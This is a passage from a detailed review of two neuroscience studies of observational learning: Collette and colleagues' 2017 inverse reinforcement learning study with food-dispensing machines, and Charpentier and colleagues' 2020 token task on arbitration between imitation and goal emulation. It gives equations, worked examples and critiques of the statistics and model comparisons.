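Here $i$ runs from 1 for the demonstrator's favourite food to 3 for his least favourite. The unchosen machine gets the same constants in reverse order, and the machine not on offer stays the same. The proportions also have to be rescaled to sum to 1, which the published equations leave out. Suppose the constants are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and both machines on offer start at one third for each food. The machine the demonstrator chooses moves to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other moves to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If he makes the same choice again, the chance of his favourite food from the chosen machine rises to 0.66.

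A strict Bayesian who saw the foods would learn nothing about a machine that the demonstrator hadn't played. The shortcut updates the estimate for that machine anyway, because the demonstrator tends to pass over machines that have disappointed him. The researchers estimated the constants from the choices because they didn't know what observers believed at the start or how consistently observers expected the demonstrator to choose.

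Unlike the full model, the shortcut uses the same constants on every trial, so the order of the demonstrator's choices doesn't matter. Beliefs about a machine depend only on how often he took it and how often he passed it over, and an imitator could keep exactly the same tallies.

### The rival models

The main rival was imitation with a parameter for similarity. Each machine starts with a value of 0.5. When the demonstrator chooses a machine, its value moves towards 1 at a learning rate $\eta$. To cope with the dissimilar demonstrator, the model can turn the values upside down when the observer chooses for herself:

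$$V_{\text{self}} = (1 - \theta)\,V + \theta\,(1 - V)$$

If a machine has a value of 0.8 based on the demonstrator's choices, an observer with $\theta = 0$ also values it at 0.8. An observer with $\theta = 1$ values it at 0.2, and one with $\theta = 0.5$ is indifferent.

This version of imitation never lowers the value of a machine that the demonstrator rejects, so the values can only rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, machines that he chose 53, 33 and 14 times would end up at 0.998, 0.985 and 0.89, although he clearly preferred the first. A lower learning rate delays this problem. The counterfactual version of imitation removes the problem by also moving the rejected machine's value towards 0, with a separate learning rate.

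In another rival model, which Collette and colleagues call probabilistic rank order, the observer learns how the demonstrator ranks the machines but ignores what they dispense. Three machines can be ranked in six ways. After each of the demonstrator's choices, the observer uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the rankings that make that choice likely, and then chooses between machines according to their expected ranks.

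### Why the middle machine matters

An observer who inverts the demonstrator's preferences and one who infers the foods will agree about which machine is best and which is worst. They can disagree about the one in between. Suppose the machines dispense these foods:

| Machine | Olives | Crisps | Chocolate | How often the demonstrator takes it when offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 80% |
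| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

An imitator who learns equally from chosen and rejected machines ends up with values near 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Inverting them gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Machine B stays at 0.5, halfway between the other two, whatever the value of $\theta$.

Now take two observers, Ann and Ben, who have correctly inferred what the machines dispense. Both give chocolate a value of 1 and olives a value of 0. Ann likes crisps nearly as much as chocolate (0.9), while Ben barely likes them (0.1). For Ann, machines A, B and C are worth 0.28, 0.66 and 0.88. For Ben they are worth 0.12, 0.34 and 0.72. If all three observers choose by softmax with $\beta = 5$ and see each pair equally often, they take each machine this often when it is on offer:

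| Observer | A (worst) | B (middle) | C (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting imitator | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Ann, who likes crisps | 9% | 56% | 85% |
| Ben, who doesn't | 15% | 44% | 91% |

Ann and Ben differ by 12 percentage points on the middle machine but by only 6 on each of the others. Inverted imitation cannot produce this pattern because it contains no information about crisps. The argument depends on the demonstrator choosing the middle machine about half the time. Collette and colleagues say this was approximately true because his tastes and the machines were both evenly spaced. They added this explanation after reviewers asked why the models should differ.

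### What the observers chose

Observers learned a lot from both demonstrators. Collette and colleagues compared how often each observer chose the machines that were good for her with how often the demonstrator chose the ones that were good for him. The rank correlation was 0.7 for the similar demonstrator and 0.6 for the dissimilar one. Observers did somewhat worse with the dissimilar demonstrator (p = 0.04), but the p-value came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. The reviewers worried that the researchers had switched to a one-tailed test after the usual two-tailed test did not reach significance. Collette and colleagues replied that learning from someone with opposite tastes should be harder, which is reasonable, though the result is still borderline.

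The pattern across machines is more informative. Once the demonstrators' own learning had levelled off, observers chose the machine that was best for them equally often in both sessions (p > 0.6), but with the dissimilar demonstrator they chose the middle machine less often and the worst one more often (both p < 0.05). This counts against simple inversion, because observers who copied and inverted imperfectly should have chosen the best machine less often and the worst one more often, with no change in the middle one. But an observer who had worked out exactly what every machine dispensed should have done about equally well in both sessions, so the extra choices of the worst machine probably also reflect mistakes in the inference.

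The shortcut version of inverse RL explained the choices better than imitation in both sessions and for almost every participant. It also explained them better than counterfactual imitation and the ranking model did, most clearly with the dissimilar demonstrator. As expected, its main advantage over imitation was on the middle machine. Observers varied a lot in how often they chose that machine, and inverse RL matched this variation much better than imitation did.

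The comparison could also tell the models apart. When the researchers tested it on simulated choices, the model that had generated the choices generally fitted them best, especially with the dissimilar demonstrator. Inverse RL therefore didn't win the comparison just because it could reproduce the other models' choices. The researchers summarised this check in tables called confusion matrices.

This leaves an important doubt about why it won. In their reply to the reviewers, Collette and colleagues acknowledge that the three constants, which are supposed to describe how beliefs change, can also reflect an observer's own tastes, and add that they implicitly account for how similar she is to the demonstrator. So if Ann chooses the middle machine more than Ben does, the fitted constants can reflect this, whether or not either has thought about crisps. None of the rival models had a parameter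 that could do the same. An imitation model with one extra parameter for how attractive the middle machine is might have fitted nearly as well. The confusion matrices don't rule this out, because they cover only the models the researchers included.

The researchers describe a better test but did not run it. The observer would watch a demonstrator play a new set of machines, then choose between a new machine and an old one. If she knew what foods they dispense, she could compare them directly. An imitator would have learned only how often the demonstrator chose each machine over the others in its own set, which is little help in comparing machines from different sets. Success on such pairs would be much stronger evidence that observers had inferred the foods.

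### Value in another person's terms

The researchers expected the TPJ to respond when beliefs changed and the dmPFC to be involved in using those beliefs. Each trial showed the two machines first and the demonstrator's choice after a varying delay, so the researchers could look separately for activity related to expected value and activity related to learning.

They first looked for brain areas whose activity followed the value of the demonstrator's option, calculated from the foods that the model inferred. An option can have different values to the demonstrator and the observer. In the example above, machine A is excellent for the demonstrator and bad for Ann. If a brain area follows the value to the demonstrator, its activity should rise with that value whether or not he shares Ann's tastes. If it follows the value to Ann, its activity should rise with the demonstrator's value when their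 tastes are similar and fall when they are dissimilar.

Activity in a cluster in the dmPFC correlated positively with the demonstrator's values in both sessions, with no significant difference between sessions (p > 0.5). No area followed the observer's own values in this way. Collette and colleagues conclude that observers were simulating what it would be like to be the other person. This fits with observers using inverse RL, because an observer needs the demonstrator's point of view to make sense of his choices, and needs her own only when she chooses for herself.

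The positive relationship in both sessions isn't enough to show this. The demonstrator usually takes the machine he values more, so an area that merely predicted his choice would behave in much the same way. The researchers therefore ran two versions of the analysis that differed only in whether the expectation came from inverse RL or from imitation. Inverse RL explained activity in the front part of the dmPFC better, with an exceedance probability above 0.95. This is useful evidence, but the comparison used the basic imitation model, whose values can only rise. A better model of how people predict choices might have fit more closely.

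When the demonstrator's choice appeared, activity in several regions tracked how much beliefs about the chosen machine changed, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. These regions were the TPJ, the neighbouring posterior superior temporal sulcus, the preSMA, the dorsal striatum and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. In the shortcut model with the constants used earlier, the first choice of a machine shifts beliefs by 0.10 bits and the second by 0.08. The signals were similar for both demonstrators. Collette and colleagues note that changing beliefs about the foods also changes the machine's value, so activity in the striatum and preSMA might reflect changes in value. Both areas had already appeared in studies of learning from one's own rewards.

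They also looked for the imitation model's prediction error, but found no brain area where it was significant after correction for multiple tests. This null result might suggest that observers weren't imitating, since Burke and colleagues had found an action prediction error in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. But the error in the 2017 model is always positive and shrinks each time the demonstrator chooses the same machine again, and it would be a poor signal to look for if people learn about his actions in some other way.

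The results for the inverse RL signals are more robust than in the first version of the paper. At first, the researchers corrected for multiple tests only within small spheres around locations from their own earlier studies. After the reviewers called this arbitrary, the researchers corrected over the whole brain, and the main results remained significant. To estimate the size of each effect, they also located the region for each participant using everyone else's data, which avoids choosing the spot where that participant's own signal happened to be strongest.

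### Does the signal predict good choices?

If the dmPFC helps observers use what they infer, those with a stronger signal there should choose better. Collette and colleagues scored each observer by comparing how often she and the dissimilar demonstrator chose their respective best, middle and worst machines. A score near 1 meant that she did as well for herself as he did for himself, and a score of 0 meant that she copied him. The score correlated with the strength of the value signal in the dmPFC (R = 0.39, p < 0.01). Its correlation with the update signal in the TPJ was 0.17, which was not significant (p > 0.25).

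With 43 people, a correlation of 0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.62, so the link could be quite weak. There is also little evidence that the dmPFC predicts performance better than the TPJ does. If we treat the two correlations as independent, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.28).

The score has the same problem as the model comparison, because it depended heavily on how often observers chose the middle machine over the worst one. An observer like Ben, who knows exactly what the machines dispense but doesn't care for crisps, could score lower than someone whose tastes happen to be spaced like the demonstrator's. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in taste instead of skill.

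When observers chose for themselves after watching the dissimilar demonstrator, activity in an area further forward in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how much they valued the machine they chose. This would be consistent with observers using the demonstrator's tastes to work out which foods the machines gave, then choosing according to their own.

None of this shows that the dmPFC is necessary for the inference. The brain-stimulation experiment in *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning the predictability* comes closest, but it targeted a point about 3 cm from the centre of the 2017 cluster, next to the preSMA. Dampening that area made 30 participants choose worse after they had seen only the actions of a skilled demonstrator, but had no detectable effect when they could also see the demonstrator's rewards. This supports a role for the area around the preSMA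 in learning from observed actions, but doesn't test whether the front of the dmPFC represents value in someone else's terms.

### How much the design decided

The task made inference unusually attractive. Participants learned the demonstrator's tastes just before watching him play, and the researchers checked that they remembered them. They also knew which foods were possible and had 100 chances to watch. With the dissimilar demonstrator, copying would have earned them the food they liked least. Outside a laboratory, most observers know less about the person they are watching and lose less by copying. People can make this inference under good conditions, and even three-year-olds use what they infer about other people's preferences in their own choices, but this doesn't tell us how often people do so in everyday life.

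The session with the similar demonstrator partly answers this, since copying would have worked there and inverse RL still fitted better. But the same people took part in both sessions and had the same lesson about food before each. Some had already watched the dissimilar demonstrator, so they had good reason to keep thinking about what the machines dispensed. The flexible constants could also have improved the inverse RL model's fit in this session.

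Simulating the demonstrators gave the researchers exact control over what participants saw. All the participants said afterwards that they had believed the demonstrators were real, so they probably thought of them as people. However, the study had no session in which participants knew they were watching a computer, so it can't show whether the dmPFC signal depends on thinking about a person. The same calculation might help predict any system with known preferences. The simulated demonstrators were also more regular than people, with evenly spaced tastes and a fixed amount of randomness.

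The study was also not designed to detect people changing strategy. Each model applied a single strategy to all 50 of an observer's choices in a session. If she switched between copying actions and inferring goals, the comparison would favour whichever strategy fitted her choices better overall. Two years later, Charpentier and colleagues still described how the brain chooses between imitation and emulation as an open question. Studying it required a task in which each strategy was more useful at some times than at others.

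## 2020: a task and a model for switching between the two

For their 2020 study, Charpentier and colleagues designed a task in which copying and goal inference often lead to different choices, and the difficulty of each strategy changes between blocks of trials. They also wrote a model in which control shifts towards whichever strategy currently seems more reliable, an idea from the 2014 work on habits and plans. O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues later extended this idea to behaviour in general in *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* (2021).

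### The token task

The task has green, red and blue tokens. At any time one colour is worth 10 cents and the other two are worth nothing. Tokens come from three slot machines, and the proportions of green, red and blue on the front of each machine show how likely it is to give each colour. On each trial one machine is unavailable, so the player chooses between the other two.

In each block of 30 trials, the participant watches the demonstrator play 20 times and plays 10 times herself. She knows that the demonstrator knows which token is valuable and always picks the better machine. She also knows that the valuable token will change many times, but not when. Over eight blocks, she sees 160 of his choices and makes 80 of her own.

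Participants practised before they went into the scanner. For the first few minutes, the computer showed them which token was valuable on each trial, so they only had to learn how to read the machines. They then did two blocks of the full task. In the scanner, they saw the machines for two seconds, then a video of the demonstrator pressing a button, then the token he won, with variable delays in between as in 2017. On their own trials, participants had two seconds to choose.

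In stable blocks the valuable token changed once, around the middle, and in volatile blocks it changed five times. The blocks also differed in each machine's mix of tokens, which was either lopsided (75%, 20% and 5%) or more even (50%, 30% and 20%). Charpentier and colleagues call the even mixes high token uncertainty. The table shows their predictions for the two combinations where one strategy should gain, and what follows for the other two.

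| | Lopsided mixes | Even mixes |
|---|---|---|
| One change of goal | Both strategies are fairly easy | Emulation is harder, so imitation should gain |
| Five changes of goal | Imitation is harder, so emulation should gain | Both strategies are harder |

When the goal changes often, the demonstrator's past choices quickly go out of date. When the mixes are even, knowing the goal is less useful, because the best machine gives the valuable token only half the time. Changing the mixes doesn't make the demonstrator less consistent, because he picks the better machine no matter how small the difference is.

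### Why one machine is always unavailable

Suppose the lopsided machines look like this:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

Green is valuable, and the demonstrator takes A over B. On the next trial A is unavailable, so he takes C over B, because C at least has some green. The observer then chooses between A and C. She has a 20% chance of a green token if she repeats his latest choice and takes C, and a 75% chance if she works out that he wants green and takes A.

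If all three machines had been available on every trial, the demonstrator would have chosen A both times, and copying him would have worked as well as inferring his goal until the goal changed. Levy and colleagues explain that emulation can lead to a different choice from imitation only when the observer and the demonstrator have different options.

The unavailable machine also affects how much his choice reveals, as Gonzalez and Chang point out. With the machines above, every pair has one choice that identifies the goal and one that leaves two possibilities:

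| Machines on offer | Identifies the goal | Leaves two possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (green) | B (red or blue) |
| B and C | B (red) | C (green or blue) |
| A and C | C (blue) | A (green or red) |

If all three goals are equally likely, only a third of his choices will identify the goal on their own. But two ambiguous choices can identify it together. If he takes B over A and then C over B, he must want blue, assuming his goal hasn't changed.

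The machines keep their positions throughout a block, so the task can't separate copying the demonstrator's choice of machine from copying the position he chose. The preprint calls the strategy "action imitation", while the published paper, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, uses the more cautious term "choice imitation".

### What the observer can't see

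The 2020 task hides almost the opposite of what Collette and colleagues hid in 2017:

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the demonstrator wants | Known from the lesson about his tastes | Hidden, and changes without warning |
| What each machine gives | Hidden | Shown on the machine |
| The result of his choice | Hidden | The token is visible, but not its value |
| What the observer wants | Similar to his tastes in one session, opposed in the other | The same token |
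| How he plays | Learns by trial and error, with some randomness | Knows the valuable token and never makes a mistake |

This makes the inference much easier because the observer has to consider only three possible goals. So the researchers could fit the inference itself to people's choices and didn't need a shortcut like the one in 2017.

The 2020 design also avoids a problem with the 2017 one, whose fitted constants could reflect a participant's own tastes in food. The valuable token is worth 10 cents to everyone, so how much someone likes blue shouldn't matter. The disadvantage is that the observer never has to work out what someone else wants and then choose something different for herself. And few people outside a laboratory get to watch someone who knows exactly what is valuable and is never wrong.

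Hiding the value of the tokens rules out vicarious reward learning, because the observer can't tell whether a red token has earned the demonstrator 10 cents or nothing. The observer also doesn't find out the value of the tokens she wins.

Once she has seen his choice, she can learn nothing more about his goal from the colour of the token, because it depends only on the machine's mix. If he takes A over B and happens to get a blue token, he still wants green. A participant might still assume that the tokens she sees most often are the valuable ones. This assumption is mistaken but would work fairly well, since the demonstrator tends to choose machines with a lot of the valuable token. Charpentier and colleagues therefore included a model of this assumption, in which a token's value rises whenever either player wins it and falls when they don't.

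### Inferring the valuable token

The equations here follow the 2019 preprint. Levy and colleagues adapted their models from the published paper, and their rules for inferring the goal and for reinforcing observed choices match those in the preprint.

The emulation model holds a probability for each token being the valuable one. All three start at 1/3. Before each new observation, the model allows for the possibility that the goal has changed. For the green token,

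$$V_g^{\text{prior}}(t) = \lambda\,V_g(t-1) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{V_r(t-1) + V_b(t-1)}{2}$$

It then applies Bayes' rule, with a likelihood that is always 1 or 0:

$$V_g(t) = V_g^{\text{prior}}(t) \times P(\text{choice} \mid g)$$

The other two tokens get the same treatment, and the three results are rescaled to sum to 1.

Levy and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the probability that the goal has stayed the same. It has to be below 1, because at 1 a token's probability could never rise again after falling to 0. Charpentier and colleagues mostly fixed it at 0.99, since simulated observers did best with a value just below 1. Taken literally, 0.99 means that the observer expects the goal to change about once in 100 observations, while in the task it changed once or five times in 30 trials. But the exact value often makes no difference, because a choice that identifies the goal raises that goal's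 probability to 1 whatever $\lambda$ is.

Suppose an observer is sure that red is valuable, and the goal then changes to green. Before the next observation, her probabilities are 0.99 for red and 0.005 each for green and blue. What happens next depends on which machines the demonstrator is offered:

- If he takes A over B, only green fits, and its probability goes from 0.005 to 1. The goal update signal is 7.6 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits for a choice that confirms red and rules out the others.
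- If he takes C over B, red is ruled out, and green and blue get 0.5 each.
- If he takes A over C, both green and red fit. She is still 99.5% sure of red and doesn't notice the change.

The value of each machine is the chance that it gives the valuable token, according to these beliefs:

$$Q_i^{\text{EM}} = p_{i,g}V_g + p_{i,r}V_r + p_{i,b}V_b$$

Here $p_{i,g}$ is the share of green on machine $i$, and the other $p$ terms are the shares of the other colors. If the observer thinks green and blue are equally likely, machine A is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.40. The softmax rule then applies to the two available machines, with its own parameter $\beta_{\text{EM}}$.

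### Imitation as reinforcement

In the original model of imitation, the demonstrator's choices reinforce the machines directly. Every machine starts with a value of 0. The value of the one he takes moves towards 1, and the value of the one he rejects moves towards −1:

$$Q_{\text{chosen}}^{\text{IM}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}}^{\text{IM}} + \alpha\,(1 - Q_{\text{chosen}}^{\text{IM}})$$

$$Q_{\text{rejected}}^{\text{IM}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{rejected}}^{\text{IM}} + \alpha\,(-1 - Q_{\text{rejected}}^{\text{IM}})$$

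The unavailable machine keeps its value. With $\alpha = 0.3$, if the demonstrator chooses B over C, B's value rises to 0.3 and C's falls to −0.3. If the demonstrator then chooses A over B, A's value rises to 0.3 and B's falls to −0.09. An imitator choosing between B and C will then lean towards B, even though the demonstrator has just rejected it. A softmax rule with a separate parameter, $\beta_{\text{IM}}$, again gives the probability of each choice.

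This is closer to the 2017 study's counterfactual imitation than to its main imitation model, because it learns from rejected options as well as chosen ones. It does not use the colours on the machines.

### Reliability and the arbitration weight

The model measures the reliability of emulation by how clearly the inferred goal favours one machine. It uses Shannon entropy, which is low when one value is much larger than the others and high when they are similar:

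$$H = -\sum_i Q_i^{\text{EM}} \log_2 Q_i^{\text{EM}}$$

$$R_{\text{EM}} = 1 - \frac{H - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum come from fitting the emulation model to each participant's practice trials. For illustration, suppose they are 0.992 bits (the entropy when she knows the goal and the mixes are lopsided) and 1.585 bits (when all three machines seem equally good). The even machines have the same pattern as the lopsided ones: A is 50% green, 30% red and 20% blue, B is 20%, 50% and 30%, and C is 30%, 20% and 50%. Reliability then takes these values:

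| What the observer believes | Lopsided mixes | Even mixes |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the goal | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Two goals are equally likely | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| All three goals are equally likely | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, emulation counts as more reliable when the observer is unsure which of two goals the demonstrator has and the machines are lopsided than when she knows the goal and the machines are even. Yet his choices reveal the goal equally well in both kinds of block, since he takes A over B only if he wants green. "Emulation reliability" therefore depends heavily on how different the machines are, as well as on how well she has understood him.

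The reliability of imitation depends on the action prediction error, which measures how far the value of the machine he chose falls short of 1:

$$\text{APE} = 1 - Q_{\text{chosen}}^{\text{IM}}$$

$$R_{\text{IM}} = 1 - \frac{|\text{APE}| - |\text{APE}|_{\min}}{|\text{APE}|_{\max} - |\text{APE}|_{\min}}$$

These limits also come from the practice trials. If the demonstrator keeps choosing the same machine, the errors shrink and imitation becomes more reliable. An unexpected choice makes it less reliable.

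Gonzalez and Chang write that a strategy gains weight when it predicts the demonstrator's choices accurately and loses weight when those choices are unexpected. This describes imitation reliability well, but not emulation reliability, which measures confidence rather than accuracy. The observer who failed to notice the change from red to green is wrong about the goal, but with lopsided machines her emulation reliability is still close to 1. In the 2014 model, by contrast, the reliability of both habits and plans depended on how well they had recently predicted events.

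The arbitration weight combines the two reliabilities with a personal bias $\delta$, which is positive for someone who leans towards emulation:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_{\text{EM}} - R_{\text{IM}} + \delta)}}$$

If both strategies are equally reliable and $\delta$ is 0, each gets half the control. The probability of choosing the left machine is then a weighted average of what the strategies recommend:

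$$P(\text{left}) = \omega\,P^{\text{EM}}(\text{left}) + (1-\omega)\,P^{\text{IM}}(\text{left})$$

This model has four free parameters: $\beta_{\text{EM}}$, $\beta_{\text{IM}}$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$. A second version also lets $\lambda$ vary from person to person. Charpentier and colleagues compared both versions with seven simpler models. Two used only emulation as described above, and two used only imitation, one of them with a learning rate that rises after surprising choices. Two more replaced the Bayesian inference with reinforcement, so that a token's value moves gradually towards 1 when a choice fits that token being the goal and towards −1 when it doesn't. The last was the model of learning from the tokens that appear.

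### The revised version

After the second imaging study failed to reproduce the brain signals they had linked to imitation, Charpentier and colleagues simplified the model. In one-step imitation, the observer picks whichever of the two available machines the demonstrator chose most recently:

$$P^{\text{IM}}(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_{\text{IM}}\,x}}$$

Here $x$ is 1 if he chose the left machine more recently, −1 if he chose the right one more recently, and 0 if he hasn't chosen either. There is no learning rate. The name is slightly misleading, because if the machine he chose last is now unavailable, the observer has to look further back and remember which of the other two he took most recently.

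Levy and colleagues use the same name for a different rule. In their version, an imitator picks at random when the mentor's last choice is unavailable. The two rules therefore differ exactly when the imitator can't copy that choice.

The revised weight leaves out the reliability of imitation:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_{\text{EM}} + \delta)}}$$

Imitation becomes the fallback, used more when emulation is unreliable. *Previous action NOT available* (2020), one of the brain maps Charpentier shared on the public archive NeuroVault, likewise describes arbitration in the revised model as depending only on emulation reliability. The NeuroVault description of the whole collection describes the model as exploratory and not pre-registered.

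Dropping imitation reliability changes the meaning of $\delta$. Emulation reliability is meant to stay at or above 0, so someone with $\delta = 0$ now gives emulation at least half the control on every trial. If her emulation reliability averages 0.5, she needs a $\delta$ of about −0.5 to divide control roughly equally, so a slightly negative value doesn't mean that she prefers imitation.

It also removes the original reason for expecting more emulation in volatile blocks. In the first version, an unexpected choice makes imitation less reliable and shifts control to emulation. In the revised version, a change of goal can only affect $\omega$ through the observer's beliefs. If the demonstrator's next choice leaves the observer unsure between two goals, emulation becomes less reliable and the observer imitates more. Frequent changes should therefore slightly favour imitation, unless the sequences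 in the volatile blocks happened to be more informative.

### A worked example

This invented example uses the revised equations and the machines described above. The demonstrator first chooses B over C, so red must be valuable. He then chooses A over B, so the goal must have changed to green. On the next trial, A is unavailable, so the observer has to choose between B and C.

Emulation favours C, which has more green than B. One-step imitation favours B, because the demonstrator has chosen B but never C. Suppose the observer has $\delta = -0.5$, $\beta_{\text{EM}} = 10$ and $\beta_{\text{IM}} = 2$, and that the entropy limits are the same as before. The table shows how her choice is calculated for both kinds of machine, using unrounded values at each step.

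| Step | Lopsided mixes | Even mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of green from B and from C | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.30 |
| Probability of C under emulation | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Probability of C under imitation | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Entropy of the three machine values | 0.992 bits | 1.485 bits |
| Emulation reliability | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Arbitration weight $\omega$ | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Probability of choosing C | 0.55 | 0.37 |

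She is slightly more likely to choose C, the emulation option, when the machines are lopsided, and more likely to choose B, the imitation option, when they are even. In both cases she has seen the same choices and is equally sure about the goal.

The change in $\omega$ accounts for most, but not all, of this difference. If the weight had stayed at 0.62, the probability of C would still have fallen to 0.50 with the even machines, because emulation gives C a lower probability when the machines are similar. So choosing less like an emulator in the even blocks doesn't by itself show that people have shifted control to imitation.

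The reliability measure uses the entropy over all three machines, so emulation can count as reliable even when the options available to the observer are fairly close. With the lopsided machines in this example, emulation counts as perfectly reliable because A is so much better than the others, but the observer can't choose A, and the two machines she can choose are both poor.

The result also depends on how one-step imitation is defined. Under Levy and colleagues' rule, imitation would give B and C equal chances, because the demonstrator last chose A. If nothing else changed, the observer would favour C in both cases, choosing it with probability 0.70 when the machines are lopsided and 0.60 when they are even.

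### How far the weight can move

In the revised model, reliability alone can't move a person all the way from one strategy to the other. As it goes from 0 to 1, the weight changes by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1+\delta)}} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta}}$$

The curve is steepest where the two strategies have equal weight, so the change is largest when $\delta = -0.5$, where $\omega$ goes from 0.38 to 0.62. People with a stronger bias change less. With $\delta = 2$, for example, $\omega$ only goes from 0.88 to 0.95. The limits on entropy come from practice trials, so these figures depend on reliability staying between 0 and 1 in the main task. The original version allowed larger changes, because the difference between the two reliabilities can range from −1 to 1. With $\delta = 0$, $\omega$ would go from 0.27 to 0.73.

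The model therefore describes gradual shifts in control rather than a switch from one strategy to the other. Charpentier likewise told Caltech that people's behaviour is a mix of both strategies. But the equation, not the data, limits how far the weight can shift. It has no parameter for how strongly a person responds to reliability. If it multiplied the distance of reliability from 0.5 by 10, the weight could go from 0.01 to 0.99. Small changes in the fitted weights are therefore not evidence that people shift gradually, since this model couldn't have produced large ones.

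The weighted average also does not show that people blend the two strategies within a single choice. An observer who used only emulation on 62% of such trials and only imitation on the other 38% would make the same choices, on average, as one who combined them on every trial. Charpentier and colleagues describe $\omega$ as the probability of relying on emulation on a given trial.

The limit also makes arbitration hard to distinguish from a constant mixture of the two strategies. If the observer in the worked example always had $\omega = 0.52$, she would choose C 48% of the time with lopsided machines and 44% with even ones. The revised model predicts 55% and 37%. The two models' predictions differ by only about seven percentage points for each type of machine, and each participant makes 80 choices, many of them on trials where the strategies agree. The preprint mentions a constant mixture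 as the main alternative to arbitration, but none of the ten models it describes has a constant weight.

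## 2020: what the two imaging studies found, and what failed to replicate

Charpentier and colleagues ran the token task with two separate groups of 30 people. Both groups seemed to mix imitation with emulation, and in both, activity in several brain regions varied with the emulation part of the model. The brain signals for imitation appeared only in the first group.

The researchers scanned the first group between November 2017 and January 2018. Before collecting more data, they publicly registered their models, their methods for fitting them and their plan for the brain analysis. They then recruited 33 new people, excluded three, and repeated everything. An imaging analysis involves so many decisions that researchers can easily favour their hypothesis without meaning to, and preregistration helps guard against this. The scanner was upgraded between the studies, so the findings that replicated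 probably don't depend on one particular machine.

### Signs of both strategies

In the first test, which didn't involve the arbitration model, the researchers calculated two scores for the machine on the left for each of a participant's own choices. The action score went up by 1 each time the demonstrator had chosen the left machine and down by 1 each time he had rejected it. The token score was the sum, across the demonstrator's choices, of how much more likely the left machine was than the right one to give the valuable token, based on what each choice had revealed.

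Each score predicted what participants chose with the other held constant. The average coefficients were 0.87 for actions and 1.17 for tokens in the first study, and 0.86 and 0.84 in the second (all p < 0.0001). The scores have different scales, so these numbers don't show which strategy had more influence. Both scores counted only the observations since the last change of goal, although participants didn't know when the goal had changed.

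A pure emulator often makes the same choice as an imitator, so the researchers used simulated choices to test whether emulation alone could look like a mixture of the two strategies. The emulation-only model produced only the token effect, the imitation-only model produced only the action effect, and the arbitration model produced both. This is good evidence that participants, at least as a group, used both kinds of information.

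The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting the choices of new people, and its iBIC (lower is better).

| Model | Accuracy, Study 1 | Accuracy, Study 2 | iBIC, Study 1 | iBIC, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% | 2384 | 2368 |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% | 2448 | 2455 |
| Original arbitration | 76.5% | 74.9% | 2296 | 2321 |
| Revised arbitration | 76.5% | 76.2% | 2236 | 2241 |

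The original arbitration model correctly predicted about four more choices out of 80 than imitation alone in the first study, and about three more in the second. Imitation had higher accuracy than emulation but a worse iBIC, so neither strategy was clearly dominant. The measures may differ because accuracy counts confident and hesitant predictions equally, whereas a model's iBIC improves when it is confident and right.

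The model in which people value the tokens they see most often had an accuracy below 59% in both studies, so few participants can have made that mistake. In the second study, the arbitration model with a separate $\lambda$ for each person had the best iBIC of the preregistered models (2291), but its accuracy was only 72.1%. The researchers kept the simpler version of the arbitration model for both studies.

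### Did people change strategy?

Participants could use both strategies without switching between them when conditions change, so the researchers tested for switching by comparing how well the emulation-only and imitation-only models fitted choices in each kind of block. The numbers below are the average probability that the emulation model gave to participants' actual choices minus the average for the imitation model, so a positive number favours emulation.

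| Machines | Changes of goal | Study 1 | Study 2 | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | One | 0.051 | 0.050 | Emulation |
| Lopsided | Five | 0.059 | 0.061 | Emulation |
| Even | One | −0.053 | −0.045 | Imitation |
| Even | Five | 0.007 | 0.009 | Neither |

The researchers had predicted this pattern, and it appeared in both groups. The mix of tokens had the largest effect. Frequent goal changes made a clear difference only with the even machines, where they removed imitation's advantage.

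The arbitration weight $\omega$ showed a similar pattern. In the first study it averaged 0.60 in volatile blocks with lopsided machines and 0.47 in stable blocks with even ones. In the second study the averages were 0.55 and 0.43. The difference was highly significant in both studies (t = 15.2 and 11.0).

However, those t-values are much weaker evidence than they look. The weight $\omega$ is an estimate, and the model calculates its changes mostly from the machines' mixes and the demonstrator's choices, which the researchers controlled. If someone had pressed buttons at random, the model would still have given her a lower weight in the blocks with even machines. In the first study, the weights had a standard deviation of about 0.26 across people, but the t-value implies that the *shift* in weight had a standard deviation of only about 0.05. This hints at the same problem, since real changes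 of strategy would probably vary more from person to person.

The comparison of single-strategy models is more informative because it doesn't use $\omega$. But it has a similar problem, since emulation makes weaker predictions when the machines are alike. An emulation-only model will therefore fit less well even if people emulate as much as before.

Consider an invented observer who always gives each strategy half the control. She knows the goal, has $\beta_{\text{EM}} = 5$ and sees each pair of machines equally often. With the machines used in the earlier examples, emulation then picks the better one 86% of the time on average when the mixes are lopsided and 72% when they are even. Suppose also that imitation picks its preferred machine 80% of the time in every block, and that the two strategies prefer the same machine on half the trials. If we score her choices with single-strategy models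 that have these same settings, we get:

| Average probability given to her choices | Lopsided mixes | Even mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation-only model | 0.65 | 0.56 |
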